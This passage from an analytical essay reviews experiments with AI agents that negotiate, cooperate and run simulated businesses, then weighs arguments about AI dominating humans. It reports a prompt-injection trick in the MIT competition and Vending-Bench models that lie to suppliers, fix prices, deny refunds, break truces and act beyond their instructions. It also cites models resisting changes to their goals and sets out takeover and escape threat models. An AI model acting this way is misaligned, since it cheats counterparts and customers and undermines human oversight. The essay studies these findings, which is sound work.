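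People did better with Opus than with Haiku. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals with Opus, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus seller received an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

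The price estimates cover only deals that happened, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The extra deals could benefit both sides, but Opus agents may have taken some of them from Haiku agents that wanted the same goods. The real market had 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, so there is no obvious sign that weaker agents reduced total trade.

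The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them preferred Opus's trades and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

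Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard, and others had asked them to be nice. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly change the chance of selling an item. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After allowing for that, the difference was about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. They were also trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive.

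A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), deliberately varied the instructions. Employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents, and the company then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The French technology site Clubic reports some of the results in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than the cooperative ones. Agents using Opus, the better model, scored 0.12 points higher than agents using Haiku, a difference six times as large.

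Anthropic concluded that the market in Project Swap fell short mainly because agents didn't know enough about what people wanted, rather than because they traded poorly. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Haggling over a price

An earlier Stanford study also found that stronger agents get better prices. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The second figure is larger partly because it is a share of profit rather than price. If a shop buys an item for $86 and sells it for $98 instead of $100, its profit falls by a seventh, from $14 to $12. Some agents also ignored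 their instructions. One bought an iPhone for $900 for a buyer who had hoped to spend $500.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measured how pairs of models divided the gains from trade. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If the maximum was $100 and the minimum was $60, for example, they had $40 to divide. Five models played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in total. For 200 of the items, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

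In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported what appears to be the same study, but the models date from 2025. The table covers the 400 items for which a good deal was possible. "Share" is the average fraction of the gain a model got when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer |
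|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 96% | 47% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% | 45% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 92% | 35% | 94% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the gain in both roles and closed the most deals. As a seller, it began by asking for about three times its minimum, while the others asked for about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, so its high opening price didn't drive buyers away. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. The role mattered too. The seller always named the first price, and even o3 averaged less than half of the gain as a buyer.

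Buyers did worse against more skilful sellers. They got about 22% of the possible gain when the seller was o3 and about 46% when it was DeepSeek-V3, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Trading with o3 was still usually better for them than not trading.

Some models did worse than if they had refused to trade. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own minimum in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When the seller was also o3, it never did this.

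The five models differ in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of general capability. The researchers also advised every model on tactics, including high opening offers. Because o3 made large concessions, its success doesn't show that ruthlessness pays. In an MIT competition described in GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents often walked away from an openly ruthless one.

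### Creating joint value

When a negotiation covers several issues, skilled negotiators can increase the total gain as well as their share of it. Suppose an early start date is worth 30 points to a job applicant and lowers the employer's score by 10. If the applicant accepts a salary cut that moves 20 points to the employer in return for the early start date, each side gains 10 points. To find such a trade, they have to work out which issues matter more to each of them.

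*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several issues, and each model negotiated it with a copy of itself. Joint value is the two sides' total gain compared with walking away. The table gives some of the average joint values on a normalised scale.

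| Negotiators | Joint value | Joint value with planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the planning aid, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 created significantly more joint value than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash created significantly less. So Opus, which got its owners better prices in Project Deal, was worse than the students at finding agreements that benefited both sides. Formatting errors may explain part of Opus's shortfall. In other negotiations in the study, it often added comments to a final answer that had to follow a strict format, and the researchers scored a negotiation as a failure if they couldn't verify an agreement.

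The planning aid was extra software that made a model keep track of what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. It helped several of the weaker models a lot and GPT-5 hardly at all. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. Working out what a partner wants may therefore be important for creating joint value, although the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of planning.

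A program that does well with copies of itself may not do well with strangers, as the self-taught programs in Diplomacy and Overcooked showed. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with students. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the joint gain and the students got 39.7%. In a hiring case with seven issues, GPT-5 got 46.2% even with the planning aid, and the students got 53.8%, but this difference could be due to chance.

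GPT-5 therefore clearly outscored the students only in the zero-sum case, where the two sides were dividing a fixed sum. But the two cases differed in other ways that could explain this. The students had just been coached on negotiations with several issues, and they did the hiring case later, as an assignment in their own time. In the property case, the students were always the sellers, so GPT-5 may have benefited from being the buyer.

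Some of the models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check in a simple price negotiation. When different models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, while those with better reputation scores tended to get less.

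### When reasoning makes a group poorer

Two negotiators who find a better deal can both gain from it immediately, but in a public goods game each player benefits the group by giving something up. Suppose each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution of 100 therefore returns 50 to every player, including the contributor.

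Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, and so ends up with more by keeping them, whatever the others do. If two players contribute and two don't, the contributors get 100 each and the others get 200. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used games of this kind to compare ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In one comparison, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 20%. With the payoffs above, members of a group that contributed at GPT-4o's rate would average 196 points each, compared with 120 at o1's rate.

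o1 usually keeps its points, which in a single round earns a player the most points whatever the others do. It also always leaves that player 100 points ahead of each contributor in the same group. But when Li and Shirado had groups play repeatedly, those with more reasoning models earned less in total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) let models enforce cooperation by joining a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but reasoning models such as those in the o1 series struggled to cooperate.

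Proto and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups of people with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasoning models seem to have accounted for the immediate gain from defecting better than for the later losses it causes.

Reasoning models released since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 can cooperate well in at least some situations. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all created more joint value than the students did in the job negotiation. But that was an easier test of cooperation, because the agreed terms determined both sides' scores, so neither could accept a deal and then withhold its part.

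Cooperation among more recent agents is still unreliable. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, but struggle when they have to treat each other as peers with their own goals. The company's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination. Collusion is a kind of cooperation at the expense of somebody outside the group. These findings don't establish whether a 2026 model would contribute to a public good where o1 would not.

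### The power to refuse

In these experiments, the stronger models got more only when others agreed to a deal or chose to contribute. None of the experiments measured control, the power to decide what others get regardless of what those others do. An Opus agent could persuade a Haiku agent to sell a bike cheaply, but it couldn't take the bike. In the Yale and PieArena negotiations, either side could walk away, and in the basic public goods game, no player could take the points that another had kept.

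A test of control would have to let one side change what the other gets if it refuses a deal. In the Yale negotiations, for example, researchers could let the buyer pay to make the seller worse off if there is no deal. They could then see whether more capable models gain more from such threats, and whether those models leave sellers worse off than if they had never met the buyer.

Deception can also undermine an agent's power to refuse a deal. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition got opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. An agent that could use such instructions to make its opponent accept any offer would have control, even though every deal would look voluntary.

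Participants in Project Deal let their agents accept or refuse deals without asking them. Requiring a participant's approval would have stopped a bad deal only if the participant recognised it as bad, and people whose agent was Haiku rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

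## Do ruthless language models do better?

A negotiator can also try to get more by being harsher rather than cleverer. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made little difference, but the agents were trading on behalf of colleagues, and either side could refuse any deal. Other experiments gave language models more opportunity and more reason to bully, deceive or betray each other.

### The MIT negotiation competition

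In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition for AI negotiators, inspired by Axelrod's tournaments. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for an agent, and each agent negotiated with the others in three scenarios. A buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rental contract, and a recruiter and a job candidate discussed terms of employment. The results, which cover more than 180,000 negotiations, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026.

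Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents with cold or ruthless instructions tended to do worse, though many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. The researchers looked at warmth (a friendly and sympathetic manner) separately from dominance, so an agent could have both. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more in negotiations that covered several issues. Dominant agents claimed a larger share when they reached a deal, but were more likely to end up without one.

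Getting a larger share of each deal raises an agent's total, but closing fewer deals lowers it. Suppose a dominant agent gets 60% of the gain from each deal but closes only 70% of its negotiations, while a warm agent gets 50% and closes 90%. Counting failures as zero, the dominant agent averages 42% and the warm one 45%, even though the dominant agent gets more than its partner in every deal it makes. If the dominant agent closed 80% of its negotiations, it would average 48% and do better than the warm one.

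One participant called an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan's press release, other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above everything else, as if it were a therapist, and to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It was good at reaching deals, creating joint value and claiming value for itself, and it left its counterparts satisfied.

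If ruthlessness means disregard for the other side's payoff, Therapist 2.0 may have been as ruthless as The Art of the Deal, since it used sympathy as a technique. The contrast between the two agents is therefore better evidence that open hostility hurts an agent's results than that indifference to others does.

An agent named "Inject+Voss" deceived its counterparts in a way that works only on machines. It sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. If the counterpart later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12% of all agents. This lowered its place in the competition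 because the overall ranking included those ratings.

Inject+Voss would have ranked higher if the ranking had counted only money. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so an exploited counterpart could not later retaliate or warn others. The competition therefore left out the main penalty for exploitation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away, and it hid these notes from the other side. It earned the most points in the negotiations over several issues, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied in the competition.

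OpenAI provided access to the models, and an early draft of the paper names GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. If every agent ran on the same model, model ability can't explain why some did better. The quality of their instructions still could, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have been better at writing them. Newer models might respond differently to hostility and be harder to trick.

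Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Bob was in this position in the bargaining examples above where a fight would leave him with almost nothing.

### When rejected offers are cheap

Aggressive proposals did better in another experiment. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built "Bayesian" agents in the same multiplayer bargaining games. A Bayesian agent keeps numerical estimates of what it doesn't know and updates them as evidence comes in. These agents made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they still earned the largest surplus. The language models tended to make cautious offers and earned about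 as much as people did.

An ambitious offer can earn more on average than a modest one even if it is rejected more often. An offer that brings in 30 points and succeeds 40% of the time averages 12 points, while one that brings in 10 points and succeeds 90% of the time averages 9. The ambitious offer is better still if the players can try again after a rejection. In the MIT competition, however, an agent that drove its counterpart away got nothing more from that negotiation.

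The Bayesian agents were aggressive only in asking for a lot, which requires neither threats nor lies. When it sold goods in the Yale experiment, o3 also asked for a lot. The Bayesian agents were built for this particular game, so their success may come more from good estimates than from boldness. An agent with poor estimates would make ambitious offers that nobody accepts.

### Running a vending machine

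Most negotiations in these experiments were short. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, uses a longer game, *Vending-Bench 2*, with more opportunities to cheat. A model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

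Some of the simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries arrive late, and customers write to demand refunds. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. Only the balance at the end of the year counts, so honesty and customer satisfaction earn no points unless they bring in money.

In the single-player version, a model deals with suppliers and customers but has no rival operators. Claude Opus 5 set a record there in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, but by September GPT-6 Astra had beaten it with an average of $15,515. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly attributes the $11,182 figure to the competitive version, where Opus 5 earned much less and didn't come first.

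Andon Labs found that the best models all kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and obtained goods cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Lying can help with bargaining, but it doesn't help a model keep the machine stocked all year.

### Truces and price wars

The competitive version, called Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and make agreements, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, so models that agree to keep prices high face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

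Suppose three vending machines each sell 30 cans a day for $2.50 and a can costs $1 wholesale, so each machine makes $45. If one operator secretly cuts its price to $2.40, it sells all 90 cans and makes $126, while the others make nothing. If a price war then pushes everyone down to $1.20, customers benefit but each machine makes only $6 a day. Compared with keeping the price at $2.50, the operator that cut its price first gains $81 on the first day and loses $39 each day of the war, so it comes out behind if the war lasts more than about two days. It does better if its rivals take longer to respond.

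The table compares results in the two versions for two groups of models that met in the Arena.

| Arena group | Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
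| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

In the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to. It offered other operators bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices, and it falsely told suppliers that it had better offers.

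None of this put Opus 5 ahead of Sol. Loyalty doesn't explain the ranking either, since Kimi K3 broke the fewest truces and finished last. Kimi may have done badly because it trusted a rival that cheated, or it may have been worse at running the business. The gap of about $400 between Sol and Opus 5 could be luck, because there were only six games and Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's average in the single-player version.

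Opus 5 also ignored most refund requests. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring them would save money and computation, with no clear penalty. According to TechRepublic, it paid customers $8.54 over the six games, while Sol paid $655. If both received similar complaints, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its average balance. Had Opus 5 paid refunds as Sol did, Sol's lead would have grown from about $400 to about $500.

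The same thing had happened with an earlier pair of models. GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although Opus 4.7 had earned far more when each ran alone ($10,937 against $7,524). Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. When bargaining, Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 cited real prices. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

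In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, GPT-5.5 always refused, and Fable 5 finished behind both. A seller that stays out of a cartel can benefit by selling just below the agreed price, though Andon Labs doesn't say that this decided the games.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers, though none colluded. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games in September, kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that it had already agreed on. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

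Four games are very few. If three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in the single-player version is better evidence that it was the strongest. But since all three cheated, we can't infer from its success how much cheating helped.

### A better-behaved model that earned less

Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, is the clearest case of a model that behaved well but did poorly. Its predecessors had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found neither behaviour in Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices, less often than before. Opus 4.8 did much worse than other recent Claude models in the single-player version and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

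Most of its mistakes had little to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one game for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, because it considered this "premium positioning".

Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times a game. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning contributed to its poor results. On its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and may have lost useful details. On a lower setting, it did much better but still didn't match Opus 4.7.

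Bargaining is the only weakness of Opus 4.8 that honesty might explain. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, partly by inventing quotes. Nobody has measured how much of the difference came from the lies. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 using truthful quotes, so invented ones weren't necessary to win.

A model that takes others at their word might also be less likely to lie. If so, training for good behaviour could have made Opus 4.8 more gullible. In Anthropic's tests, it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, including resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads, but it was better at refusing malicious requests. A model can be trustworthy without trusting everyone, and the strategies that did best against extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated without letting others exploit them indefinitely.

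### Short games and long ones

The benefit of betrayal depends on how long a relationship is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this by varying the chance that a match of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would end after each round. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. Strategies with higher scores became more common in the next phase, as in the evolutionary models described earlier.

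Against a partner who never forgives, as in the earlier example, defecting first is worthwhile only if another round is less likely than not. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the defector gains 2 points now and can expect to lose 18 later. If that chance is 75%, the expected loss is two-thirds of a point.

Google's Gemini models adjusted to the expected length of a match and defected almost all the time when it was likely to be very short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating in these short matches, which was disastrous for them when others defected. Cooperation was much less risky in longer matches. Of the three families, Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner had exploited it.

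Gemini's success in short matches is good evidence that ruthlessness can work. Gemini also needed some capability to recognize when it would. A program that always defected would have done as well in the shortest matches without any reasoning, but in long ones it would have lost the benefits of cooperation with any partner that retaliated.

### Did escalation win?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Only some of the crises had a fixed deadline. The models could announce one intention and act on another. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

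GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence that escalation helped. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out and won 75%. Escalating just before the end leaves the other side little time to respond, much like defecting in the last round of a repeated game.

But Gemini, the most reckless player, did worst. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it won a third of its games, compared with two-thirds for Claude. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which gave others reason to believe it, but it went further than it had said it would when the stakes rose. Deception therefore contributed to Claude's record, and it worked because Claude had been honest earlier.

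Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, as one would expect from Schelling's analysis of Chicken when both sides try to commit and neither can make the other back down. Because every model refused to concede, the simulations can't show how an escalating leader would fare against one willing to compromise. A win also means only that one leader outscored the other. The winner's country may still have been worse off than it would have been in peace, which is the comparison that matters when both sides can lose.

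Violence can also destroy the partners that a group needs. In Emergence World, a simulated society of AI agents, violent populations collapsed. By contrast, a contest that only the last survivor can win is close to zero-sum, because each death brings the remaining players closer to the prize. A player who spares a rival gains nothing unless the two can help each other against someone else, as in the three-way duel.

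### Separating ruthlessness from skill

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ in both ruthlessness and competence, as do Gemini and GPT. A model that lies well may also plan well, and a model that refuses to lie may have unrelated faults. To isolate the effect of ruthlessness, researchers would have to run the same model many times in the same game and change only its conduct. Project Swap came close. Anthropic gave otherwise identical agents ruthless or cooperative instructions, and the difference was tiny. The Vending-Bench Arena would be a harder test, because its agents can deceive each other for a simulated year.

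Such a test would be possible because models respond to instructions about conduct. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a study of AI managers cited by TechRepublic, an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Andon Labs could measure the cost of good behaviour directly by telling half of its Opus 5 agents to pay valid refunds and keep their truces.

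The value of cheating also depends on the penalties, which were very weak in the Arena. The agents could report each other to a simulated management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. In the July games, refusing refunds was worth about $108 to Opus 5. If there had been a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine, the expected penalty would have been $200, and a purely selfish operator would have paid the refunds.

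Some evidence suggests that the models would respond to such penalties. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because it thought this was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had appealed to ethics and integrity. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that its refusals depended more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm the act would cause.

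The models often realised they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse their behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because the customers weren't real. It might treat real customers better. But according to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a test from real business.

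## The argument that advanced AI would dominate humans

In most of the experiments with language models, a party that refused a deal kept what it already had. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI are worried about machines that wouldn't need anyone's agreement. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. Its goals will conflict with people's goals.
3. In a conflict, the more capable side prevails.
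4. The AI will expect to get more by prevailing than by cooperating.

If all four are true, people lose control of their future. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an earlier and more detailed version of the argument. It starts from systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion.

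Even if premise 1 is true, it doesn't imply dominance in any of the four senses, because a very capable system might have no conflict with anyone. The premise also doesn't depend on whether the world is zero-sum.

### Intelligence without ambition

Premise 2, that the future an AI would choose is bad for people, doesn't involve dominance either. The non-zero-sum objection is somewhat persuasive here, because most conflicts of interest are partial. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both want the sale. So even if Premise 2 is true, people and the AI might still be able to make a deal.

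Yann LeCun, while he was running AI at Meta, called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. In his view, people, baboons and wolves try to dominate each other because they evolved in social hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, don't. Politicians often employ people smarter than themselves, most of whom don't want the top job, and LeCun expects engineers to build AI that resembles these employees. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power.

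The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need such a desire, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a switched-off machine can't reach any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI that resisted people for this reason would be ruthless as defined earlier, because it would be indifferent to them rather than ambitious, and LeCun's examples don't rule out this kind of ruthlessness.

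Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls this reply weak and speculative. He points out that decades of development have made chess programs stronger without making them harder to control. But a chess program considers only moves on the board, so it can't resist a person who reaches for the power switch. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite tests in which language models, which unlike chess programs have some idea of their situation, resisted attempts to change their goals. Boudry thinks these models are mostly continuing the story the testers set up, as they would continue a romance or a thriller.

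### Breeding and natural selection

Ruthless AI could also become common without anyone intending it, as Hawks do in a population of Doves. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI companies amounts to natural selection, which will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the result depends on who controls reproduction. People bred dogs for obedience, and AI companies and their customers likewise favour helpful, docile systems.

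In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels objected that this comparison is too reassuring. According to Boudry's summary, they argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does affect how easy a system is to control. When a company publishes a model's files, anyone can copy and alter the model, and later users may prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. If some systems escaped, attempts to eliminate them would favour the ones hardest to eliminate, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

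Boudry answers that humans are still breeding AI even if many people do it with different aims. Thousands of people with different tastes created the dog breeds, and a program that criminals breed for crime still serves them. He agrees that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and he would probably ban them. But he expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

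Muir's hens suggest a problem with relying on breeders. A breeder who selects hens only for eggs could favour birds that attack their cage-mates, even though they never go wild. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever model earns the most could favour one that deceives suppliers, as several models did in Vending-Bench. Customers who prefer honest AI can only select against the dishonesty they notice.

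Hendrycks's conclusion is about AI displacing humans. Within a single population, the losses Hawks suffer from fighting each other limit their spread. Such losses would not hold back AI systems if they dealt mainly with people and seldom fought each other.

### Would the more capable side win?

In premise 3, "dominance" has to mean control. An AI that only outscored people might make them richer, as o3 usually did for the buyers it bargained with.

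Phelps's examples count against this premise only when the two sides are fairly close in power, because a commitment to fight doesn't deter an opponent strong enough to gain by fighting anyway. A clever machine might also make commitments of its own.

Stuart Russell compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what people decide. People gained this control by becoming able to clear or protect forests, rather than by winning a war against gorillas, and gorillas could do nothing about what people did to the forests. The comparison supports premise 3 if the gap between AI and people becomes as large as the gap between people and gorillas, but it doesn't show how an AI running on a computer in someone's building would reach such a position.

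Erik Hoel doubts that advanced AI could dominate humans. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines an opponent a hundred times smarter than any human that has to play chess with only its king and pawns. Even a casual player would beat it. He thinks the best human players would probably also beat it consistently at the computer strategy game StarCraft if they had a 30-second head start. In a war for the world, he argues, humanity would start with nearly all the resources, and no amount of intelligence can predict a chaotic world far ahead.

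These examples show that a large enough material advantage beats intelligence, but not that humanity would keep its advantage. One of Hoel's readers replied that people would probably hand over decisions voluntarily because an AI made better ones, until they could no longer manage without it. Participants in Project Deal had already let agents buy and sell for them without checking with them first. An AI that wanted control would have good reason to be useful and obedient in the meantime. Another reader pointed out that an AI wouldn't need to forecast the weather if its plan worked in any weather.

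### An impossibility theorem

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) offers a proof that superhuman general AI can't exist if three conditions hold. It defines such an AI as one that outscores a representative human in at least one game, never scores lower than the human, and never plays in a way that experts judge to be below average. The players swap roles between games so that neither has an unfair advantage.

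The proof uses the centipede game. In one version, two players alternate for up to ten turns, and on each turn the player either stops the game or continues. Whoever stops on turn *k* gets *k* + 1 points and the other gets *k* − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved first gets 12 and the other gets 10. Both gain from a long game, but each would like to be the one who ends it. On turn 10, the player gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so the player will stop. The other player therefore does better by stopping on turn 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops on turn 1 and they get 2 and 0. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn much more.

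An AI that always stops at the first opportunity is never outscored, but it earns so little that it performs below average. If it waits, a person who knows its plan can outscore it by stopping one turn earlier. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn 9, the person can stop on turn 8 and win 9 to 7.

All three of Ismail's conditions favour the human:

- *Access.* The person can read the AI's code and so knows its strategy. Ismail accepts that without access the AI might be superhuman. Even with the code, people can't yet reliably work out what a large neural network will do.
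- *Rationality.* The person always chooses the best response. If people make mistakes, the AI may outscore them.
- *Freedom of the mind.* The AI can't predict the person's choices by copying their brain. Ismail recommends strict rules against such copying, but an AI might predict people well enough just by observing them.

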